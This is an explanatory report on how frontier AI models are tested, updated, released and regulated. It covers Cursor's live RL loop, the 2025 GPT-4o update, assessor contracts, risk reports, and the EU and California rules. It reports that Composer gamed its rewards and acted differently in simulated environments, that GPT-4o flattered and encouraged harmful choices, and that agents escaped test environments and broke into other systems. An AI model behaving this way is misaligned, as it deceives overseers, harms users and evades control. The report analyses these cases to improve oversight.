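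Simulating a new model's replies to old conversations is weaker at detecting rare and new dangers. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000. If a disastrous failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has less than a 10% chance of including it. The old conversations also come from people using an older model, so they don't show what people will try once they discover that the new one can do more. The method also usually simulates only one reply. OpenAI therefore presents it as an addition to deliberate attacks on the model, not a substitute.

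Long tasks that use tools are harder to replay, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to a copy of the original code and records of earlier responses. A judge model then had to pick the real session from a pair. It chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Without the code and records, it did so 11.6% of the time. The 120,000 sessions came from OpenAI employees, so the method could also help test models before internal use.

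Outside testers have no access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the method picked the better-behaved of two models about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Public chats are useful but clearly worse than private ones, so the developer has the best evidence about its own model.

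### Who sets the terms

Outside testers depend on developers for data. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Standards for these arrangements are still new, and the contracts are rarely public.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with testers. Under these terms, testers must submit any publication for written approval, and the outputs of an unreleased model are confidential. A tester who found something alarming the week before a release could tell OpenAI, but apparently could not tell the public without its consent. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It offers to pay testers, and the payment never depends on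 the result.

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore asked readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, although it made no changes to its conclusions or tone because of OpenAI's review. It considers some review reasonable to protect trade secrets. An evaluation on these terms is a useful but limited check. The tester also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, which decides who gets access to the next model.

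In September 2026, OpenAI set out four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. Security researchers follow a similar custom with software flaws, which protects users as long as the flaw isn't already doing harm. For a model about to be released, it would be safer to fix the fault before release as well as before publication.

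### Assessors inside the companies

Separating outside assessment from releases can help with short testing windows. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered whole companies, including their most capable internal models and how the companies monitored those models. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. Embedded assessors go further by working inside the developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in as a reason to have them.

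Embedding assessors in the company could also reduce the preparation needed, because an assessor who already knows the company's systems and has followed a model through training does not have to start from nothing a week before its release.

Anthropic was the first developer to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. In October 2026 it gave this access to six METR staff, according to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

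Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-like access in September. The programme that OpenAI announced on November 16 is narrower. It has four assessors, whose published terms differ:

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
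| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Transluce otherwise keeps editorial control and will report which requests OpenAI refused. The board's safety committee receives the unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee. Transluce states that its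 access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits of its work, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats that right as essential. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, both of which Brundage and colleagues had recommended for auditors.

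Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to OpenAI employees. None could read the company's internal messages. She told NPR that employees "tell you what you're missing" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance. Under that rule, an employee worried about a rushed release might well stay silent.

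OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to give them deeper access over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to do this voluntarily, but considers Altman's promise unmet. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than assessment.

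His distinction is useful. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but its main audience is the company's own researchers, so it adds more expertise than independence. METR's assessment of the training run looks stronger, because METR decides where to search and can examine failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. All four arrangements are only weeks old. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks are both longer than any window in the table of releases.

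## AI models: updates after release

A developer usually tests a model most thoroughly just before its first release, because most safety checkpoints apply to new models. The developer can then keep updating the model under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of an update that went wrong, mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. If no single update counts as a new model, those checkpoints may not be triggered again, even though the model can end up behaving quite differently from the version that passed the tests.

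### Changes that may not count as a new model

| Change | How behaviour can shift |
|---|---|
| Further training | The model picks up new habits or loses old ones, such as refusing dangerous requests |
| A new system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation | The same model becomes blunter, warmer or more willing to agree |
| New tools | A wrong answer can become a wrong action |
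| Memory of earlier conversations | Answers depend on a user's history, which a test that starts from a blank page doesn't cover |
| More computing at run time | The model reasons for longer and solves tasks it failed in the tests |
| A changed safeguard, such as a looser filter | Requests that the old filter blocked now reach the model |

Only the first of these changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, but the others can still have large effects. The scaffold that more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's score in one of Anthropic's tests did not change the weights.

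Deciding whether a change to a model is large enough to need testing is partly circular, because the best way to find out how large the change is would be to test it. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) conclude that no objective line separates an altered model from a new one. They suggest measuring the change in behaviour directly, by comparing either the two versions' abilities or their answers to individual questions. Comparing individual answers can reveal more than comparing total scores, because two versions that both score 80% can still disagree on 40% of the questions if each fails only on questions the other gets right.

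A method that takes fewer resources is to estimate the change from the amount of computing or data used in the further training. Pacchiardi and colleagues want experiments to measure how well such estimates predict behaviour.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor makes an AI code editor and its own coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company keeps training Composer on its users' behaviour. The editor records how people respond to the model's work, and Cursor turns billions of tokens (fragments of text) from these sessions into rewards for further reinforcement learning. Cursor then runs automated tests, including CursorBench, on the new version and releases it if they show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

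The hurry arises because this kind of training works best on data from the same version it is adjusting. With older data, it is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. A long review of every snapshot would therefore either stall the training or make it less reliable.

In a trial comparing versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no error margins, but Cursor has so many users that differences of this size are probably real. All three figures measure usefulness or speed, so they would not show whether the model had become more willing to write malicious code.

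Composer also learned to exploit its rewards in two ways. One involved its tool calls, which it uses for tasks such as reading a file. Cursor originally discarded any session with an invalid call, so the model learned to avoid the penalty for failing by making an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the other case, the model began asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write.

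In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how Cursor trained Tab, an earlier model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In their simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which equals p − 0.25. Showing nothing therefore gets a higher average reward whenever p is below 25%.

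Tab was meant to withhold some suggestions, because unwanted ones distract people. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, but users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the total number accepted hardly changed. Composer could similarly avoid a penalty by asking questions, but its reward did nothing to limit how often it asked. Jackson and colleagues say that the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

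Cursor runs the same tests on every snapshot before release, and a bad result can stop the release. The tests should catch a version that suddenly writes much worse code, but monitoring, and apparently not the tests, revealed the shift towards questions. The tests may also be less realistic than they look. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes tell when an environment is simulated and behaves differently there.

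The reward can also miss faults that take time to appear. Composer's users typically react within an hour of an edit, so the reward reflects what they notice in that hour. A security hole discovered a month later would be too late to affect it. Outside testing can also lag behind releases. At full speed, Cursor could release about 134 snapshots during the EU code's 20 business days of testing, so the testers' report would describe a version that users no longer had.

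Jackson and colleagues reply that live training makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users complain, and each attempt becomes in effect "a bug report". This argument is reasonable for coding, where a program that doesn't run soon annoys its user, but much weaker for faults that users enjoy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

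OpenAI's update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger.

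In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Its longer account, published later the same week, describes a combination of causes. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

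OpenAI's update went through four kinds of check. It generally did well on automated tests of ability and behaviour, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some of the in-house experts who try out each model by hand felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly raise sycophancy.

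OpenAI then acted on the good numbers despite the experts' unease, a decision it later called wrong. Neither account identifies who made that decision.

A larger user trial would probably not have helped, because users approve of flattery, so it raised the thumbs-up ratings that were supposed to reveal it. Only the experts' judgement indicated a problem.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, which it says quickly removed much of the harm, and began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems. Most users therefore had the faulty version for at least three days, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The Sunday night fix also shows that changing a system prompt can noticeably alter a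 model's behaviour within hours, without retraining.

Afterwards OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative or user trials look good. It added tests for sycophancy, gave hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it now promised to announce even small changes and explain their known limitations.

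The sycophancy tests are the easiest of these measures to maintain, since a program can run them on every update. Letting experts block a launch is more valuable for catching faults that nobody has thought of yet. It is harder to sustain, because an expert with only a vague sense that something is wrong has to hold out against colleagues who have good metrics and a launch date.

### How small changes add up

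Suppose a model wrongly helps with 1% of dangerous requests when it passes a full review. The developer then updates it every five hours, tests each version on 10,000 such requests, and blocks any version whose measured failure rate is more than one percentage point above the previous version's. Each update raises the true rate by 0.1 percentage points.

| Version | Failure rate | Rise since the previous version | Rise since the full review |
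|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 1.0% | None | None |
| Update 1 | 1.1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Update 11 | 2.1% | 0.1 points | 1.1 points |
| Update 20 | 3.0% | 0.1 points | 2.0 points |

All 20 updates would almost certainly pass, and the failure rate would triple from 1% to 3% in just over four days. The same gate would have blocked a single update that caused the whole increase.

Comparing each version with the one that passed the full review works better than setting a stricter limit. It would stop the drift at about the eleventh update, though it covers only what the developer tests. A gate with a limit of 0.1 points would block nearly a quarter of harmless updates, because two tests of the same model will differ by at least that much about half the time if the developer draws a fresh sample of requests for each test.

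The example assumes that every update moves the rate in the same direction. If each were equally likely to raise or lower it by 0.1 points, the typical change after 20 updates would be only about 0.45 points. Drift is therefore most dangerous when something, such as a flawed reward, pushes steadily in one direction. Composer's shift towards asking questions is a real example. In GPT-4o, several changes had a similar combined effect, but within a single update.

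### Reversing a small update

Supporters of frequent updates can answer that small changes are safer because they are easy to undo. Evidence from ordinary software supports this, and so does the GPT-4o case, in part. OpenAI had bundled several changes, and a week later could say only that each "may have played a part". If it had released them one at a time, the model's flattery might have become obvious after the third or fourth, and OpenAI could have withdrawn that change and kept the others.

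A trained model is harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can often remove one faulty change and keep the rest. In Cursor's loop, each snapshot starts from the previous one's weights and learns from users' reactions to that earlier version, so nobody can simply remove the tenth update and keep the next forty. If a fault goes unnoticed for ten days, as many as 48 later versions may have inherited it. The company then has to roll back and lose ten days of improvements, or try to train the fault away, which may not work completely.

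With gradual drift, there is no single bad update to undo. In the example above, undoing update 20 would lower the failure rate only from 3.0% to 2.9%. To reverse the drift, the developer would need to have kept the reviewed version and be willing to return to it.

The case for small updates is therefore strong when a fault shows up within a few hours in something the developer measures, as many coding faults do. Cassano expects Cursor's cycle to lengthen eventually, because models are taking on longer tasks and users will take longer to judge the results.

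### What the rules count as a large change

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These duties don't depend on the release of a new model, which avoids part of the trigger problem. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its first large training run, and everything its developer does to it afterwards counts as work on the same model. The developer must assess the most serious risks throughout that lifecycle, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

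A different rule applies when one company modifies another's model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the second company takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and that these duties cover only its own modification. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it expects most modifications to fall below that threshold. Although computing is easy to measure, it is a poor guide to danger because a short training run can be enough to remove a model's refusals.

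Cursor could come under either rule. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush says Cursor built the model on Kimi K2.5, another company's open model. Cassano describes part of the added training as almost on the scale of an original training run, so it may have come close to the threshold or passed it. *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents* reports that Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. Cursor would be the original developer of that model, and all later updates would be part of that model's lifecycle.

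Under the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), developers agree to run lighter tests at trigger points they choose and justify themselves. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of computing, wider access or a new tool. Dates are useful against drift because they trigger a test even if nobody thinks the model has changed.

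The code requires a developer to carry out a full review when it has reason to believe that a change has seriously undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. Examples include further training, extra tools and more computing at run time. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the review before the change reaches the market. This is stricter than a duty to revise a report, although the developer still judges whether a change is serious enough to require a review.

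The code lets a developer skip outside evaluators and the public summary of its report if a model is about as safe as one already reviewed, or safer. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reviewed model on relevant quick tests, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially add to the risk. There must also be no other known reason to expect it to be more dangerous.

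This leniency could have allowed the drift in the example if each version could serve as the reference for the next, but the code seems to prevent that. A reference model must have completed the full review itself, unless it was on the market before the code appeared, and a version that skipped parts of the review presumably hasn't completed it.

California's SB 53 leaves more to the developer. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law, requires a public report before or at the release of a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial, and must follow that framework. A developer could set a lax standard, but outsiders could see it. The law also doesn't make clear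 whether adding a new tool or allowing longer reasoning would count as modifying the model.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training by the developer. A model that began at 8 × 10^25 operations would pass that threshold after about 200 updates of 10^23 operations each. The law has no similar running total for changes in a model's behaviour.

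The AI Act takes another approach to high-risk systems, such as some medical devices. If a system continues to learn after release, its developer can describe the expected changes in advance and have them assessed once, with no new assessment when they occur. This would suit a loop like Cursor's well, but the developer would have to know in advance how far further training could change the model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for predicting this and doubt that anyone will develop one soon.

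Companies have set different rules for which model updates need safety testing. In May 2025 OpenAI tested only "potentially frontier models" for catastrophic risks such as bioweapons, and published system cards only for "big new launches", so an ordinary GPT-4o update could go out without either. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also covered small changes that add up. It required a comprehensive assessment once a model was notably more capable than the last model assessed this way, or once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The six-month limit suits a company that releases a named model every few months, but Cursor, at full speed, would produce nearly 900 snapshots in that time.

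## AI models: the release decision and the published safety report

At the leading developers, the power to refuse a release belongs mostly to the people who run the company, although boards and some governments can step in.

### Who advises and who decides

| Developer | Person or body | Role |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Recommends |
| OpenAI | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | Decides |
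| OpenAI | Board, with its Safety and Security Committee | Reviews, and can reverse a decision |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide together |
| Anthropic | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Learn of the decision afterwards, but must approve it if it relies heavily on what rivals are doing |
| Google DeepMind | A corporate governance body | Decides whether the safety case for a high-risk model is adequate |

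Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leaders appoint the advisers for one-year terms and can decide without them, so the advisers cannot "filibuster". The advisers do have the final word on whether the framework covers an ambiguous case, which is useful because a model outside the framework skips all of the framework's other checks. OpenAI's newer guidelines for training runs go further and give the head of safety a personal veto.

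OpenAI's board committee has stronger backing. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured a commitment that the committee could halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds allowed it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted one, so outsiders don't know whether the veto works.

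At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the company's safety policy and must approve the relevant decisions along with the chief executive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not explain what happens if the two disagree. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took the post in 2024, so the officer has authority but little independence from the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent, since its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its board members. But the trustees usually learn of a decision only after the two executives have made it.

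### Decisions that held and decisions that didn't

In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed the release of OpenAI's open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download, so that staff could run more safety tests. Staff trained versions of it to be dangerous in biology and hacking. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even these versions fell short of the "High" threshold, and OpenAI released the model on August 5. The delay was easy to justify because OpenAI could not recall the model once people had downloaded it. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners probably cost more, since it kept the company's best model off the general market.

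A fixed launch date can leave decision-makers with little to decide. In 2024, employees told the Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week and had sent invitations to the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful but denied cutting corners. GPT-4o met the company's limits, so the case is evidence of pressure on reviewers, not of a dangerous release. In April 2025, OpenAI released a flattering GPT-4o update despite the unease of in-house testers, who had no power to stop it.

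The best-documented case of a skipped decision dates from 2022. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve major releases, but Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without going to the board first. A former OpenAI employee described this to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it after the article appeared. The test was small, which may be why nobody at Microsoft treated it as a release.

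Companies announce the releases they hold back, but failures of these gates have mostly come out through employees and reporters. A count of known cases would therefore be a poor measure of how often the gates fail.

### Late and missing system cards

A safety report can serve as a separate checkpoint if the developer has to publish it before releasing the model. Staff then have to write down why they think the model is safe, and outsiders can find gaps in that reasoning before many people depend on the model. A report published a month after release still provides a record, but it can't delay the release.

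| Product | Release | Safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research tool | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | No system card | Not applicable |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (sabotage report only) | February 5, 2026 | February 10, 2026 | 5 days |

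The last case is the mildest because Opus 4.6 had a system card on release day, and only an additional report on whether the model might sabotage its developer's work was late. According to Anthropic (2026), the company had promised such reports because it was finding it harder to rule out dangerous research abilities with tests alone.

Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro was an experimental release, and OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so needed no system card. Both companies may have been sincere, but they avoided the safety report by reclassifying the product. Hundreds of thousands of people can use an "experimental" model. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish results only for "major deployments" and sets no date for doing so.

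### What the law requires

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a report by release day, which had been only customary. A six-week delay like Grok 4's would now probably break the law. The largest developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size, so the law depends mostly on publicity.

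SB 53 requires much less for internal use than for release. Release means making a model available to outsiders, so a developer can use one on its own code without publishing anything. Large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. OpenAI's compliance document for California and the EU covers only one risk from internal use, which is that a model gets around its overseers.

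Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2, 2025. Those that signed the code of practice send the European Commission's AI Office a full safety report by the time a model reaches the market. The office can allow up to 15 more business days if it receives an interim version. Officials therefore see more than the public does, but nobody has to approve the report before release.

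The Act's preamble excludes a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. That exclusion might not cover a model that writes a developer's commercial software. But neither law requires a company to get permission before using a model internally, and some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during internal use.

### Anthropic's switch to periodic reports

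Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of model capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause if it couldn't provide them in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced that promise with two lists: what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

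Version 3.0 also introduced the risk report, a written assessment of the danger from the company's models as a group. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, on a schedule not tied to releases. The report must cover every public model, but it must cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. This includes any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must publish a discussion of the internal model within 30 days of that determination.

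On the day this policy took effect, Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely. In its first risk report, from the same month, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of automating research with catastrophic results. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* noted that the report made no claim about Mythos Preview. When Anthropic published the Mythos Preview system card in April, staff had been using the model for at least 36 days.

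Whether Anthropic followed its own rule depends on when it determined that Mythos Preview was in scope, because the 30 days run from that date, not from the start of internal use. The policy sets no deadline for the determination. The shared date may be a coincidence, and Anthropic did run its 24-hour test first. Still, the first risk report contained nothing about the most capable model Anthropic was then using internally.

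Anthropic later narrowed the rule. Under version 3.4, from July 2026, the rule applies to an internal model only if its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models already analysed in public. This leaves out weapons risks from internal models, which is reasonable if few employees are likely to attempt such misuse. But the company still decides when the time limit starts.

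### What a periodic report gains and loses

Periodic reports can cover models that a company never releases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed an internal model, "Model 2", that was slightly more capable overall than any publicly available Claude model. A system card for a public product would not normally have mentioned it. The report also has a section on how the company reviews models before internal use.

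They also give staff a reason to look back at past practices. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. An earlier rating of chemical and biological risk had therefore been too favourable. Anthropic's report also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, lists further lapses that it disclosed, including AI agents that had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic would have had little reason to include these lapses in a card about one new model, because they were faults in the company's practices.

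Staff may also do better work if they aren't writing to meet a launch date. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. It found that the short interval pushed teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, and extended the interval to six months.

The main loss is that a release no longer has to wait for the safety report. The delay can also be long, because version 3.4 lets a report cover models only up to a date as much as 30 days before publication. The August report came out on August 14 and covered models as of July 15. If the next one appears at the six-month limit, a model that staff began using on July 16 would first appear in a risk report about seven months later. Anthropic's rule on separate updates shortens this delay for models it considers significantly more capable or dangerous, but not for models whose capability or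 danger it has underestimated.

Access inside the company has also narrowed. Version 3.0 promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. Since July, Anthropic has guaranteed it to at least 200 employees and given the others a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributes the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some material. Fewer employees can now tell if the public version leaves out something important.

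A report tied to one model can be quicker to check. METR (2026) published its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report on March 12, a month after that report appeared. METR's review of the first periodic report took about ten weeks. Both reviews came too late to affect a release, but they led Anthropic to revise what it had written.

### METR's review of the August report

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR whether Anthropic's August report supported its conclusion that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. METR's best guess was that the conclusion was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate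 for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious criticism because a finding of low risk, even if correct, is weak evidence when the methods would often miss a higher risk. Suppose a reader starts out 80% sure that the risk is low. If Anthropic's process would find low risk in 95% of cases where the risk is low and in 10% of cases where it isn't, the report should raise the reader's confidence to 97%. If the second figure were 70% instead of 10%, confidence should rise only to 84%.

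An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited also stops applying as models improve. METR published its review on October 20, 97 days after the coverage date, and by then it had assessed a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Redaction can be legitimate, since a list of weaknesses would help an attacker, but someone who read only the public version would have been too reassured.

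METR based its review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced closer access for its staff.

With far more access to private data, METR then reviewed the section on AI that automates research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, it again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But it found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. For a safety checkpoint, this disagreement about whether the warning should have been triggered matters more than the agreement about overall risk.

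The thresholds also keep changing. Anthropic revised its main definition of automated research in April and again in July, a week before the August report's coverage date, and concedes that the definition "has proven difficult to operationalize." The revisions may well be improvements, but they make it hard for a reviewer to tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because the test had changed.

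### The clause on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its required safeguards if a rival releases a model at the "High" or "Critical" level without comparable protection. OpenAI reasons that such a release raises the overall danger whatever OpenAI does, so its own safeguards then prevent less harm. For example, ChatGPT's refusal to help a criminal achieves little if the criminal can get the same help elsewhere.

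Under the framework, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Critics reply that the clause weakens the promise just when it is needed, since competition tempts companies to cut safeguards. Comparing only added risk can also let the total risk build up. Suppose each of five developers independently creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe in a given year. Each can argue that the other four already create a risk of nearly 4% and that its own model adds only about one percentage point. If all five went ahead on that argument, the total risk would be 4.9%.

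The last condition answers part of this objection. If two companies each had to remain safer than the other, they could not keep lowering their safety standards in response to each other indefinitely. But a third company with no such rule could still determine how far the others lower theirs, and OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met.

Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. It argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its rivals have strong safety measures that it hasn't matched. It makes no such commitment when a close rival lacks strong safety measures, although it says it might pause anyway. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that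 the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Anthropic has one more check than OpenAI. If the comparison with rivals is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. The report must also analyse the competition and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public. This adds a real second decision when the two executives are under the most pressure.

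### Stops from outside the company

Until recently, governments could do little about a developer's decision to release a model. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

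The first test may be the incidents in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the break-ins affected real companies. Legislators probably had planned trials in mind with that exception, so it is unclear whether an accidental escape counts. The Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle supports applying the Act more widely when a model later goes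 on the market. The case for applying it is weaker for a research model that its developer never meant to sell, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

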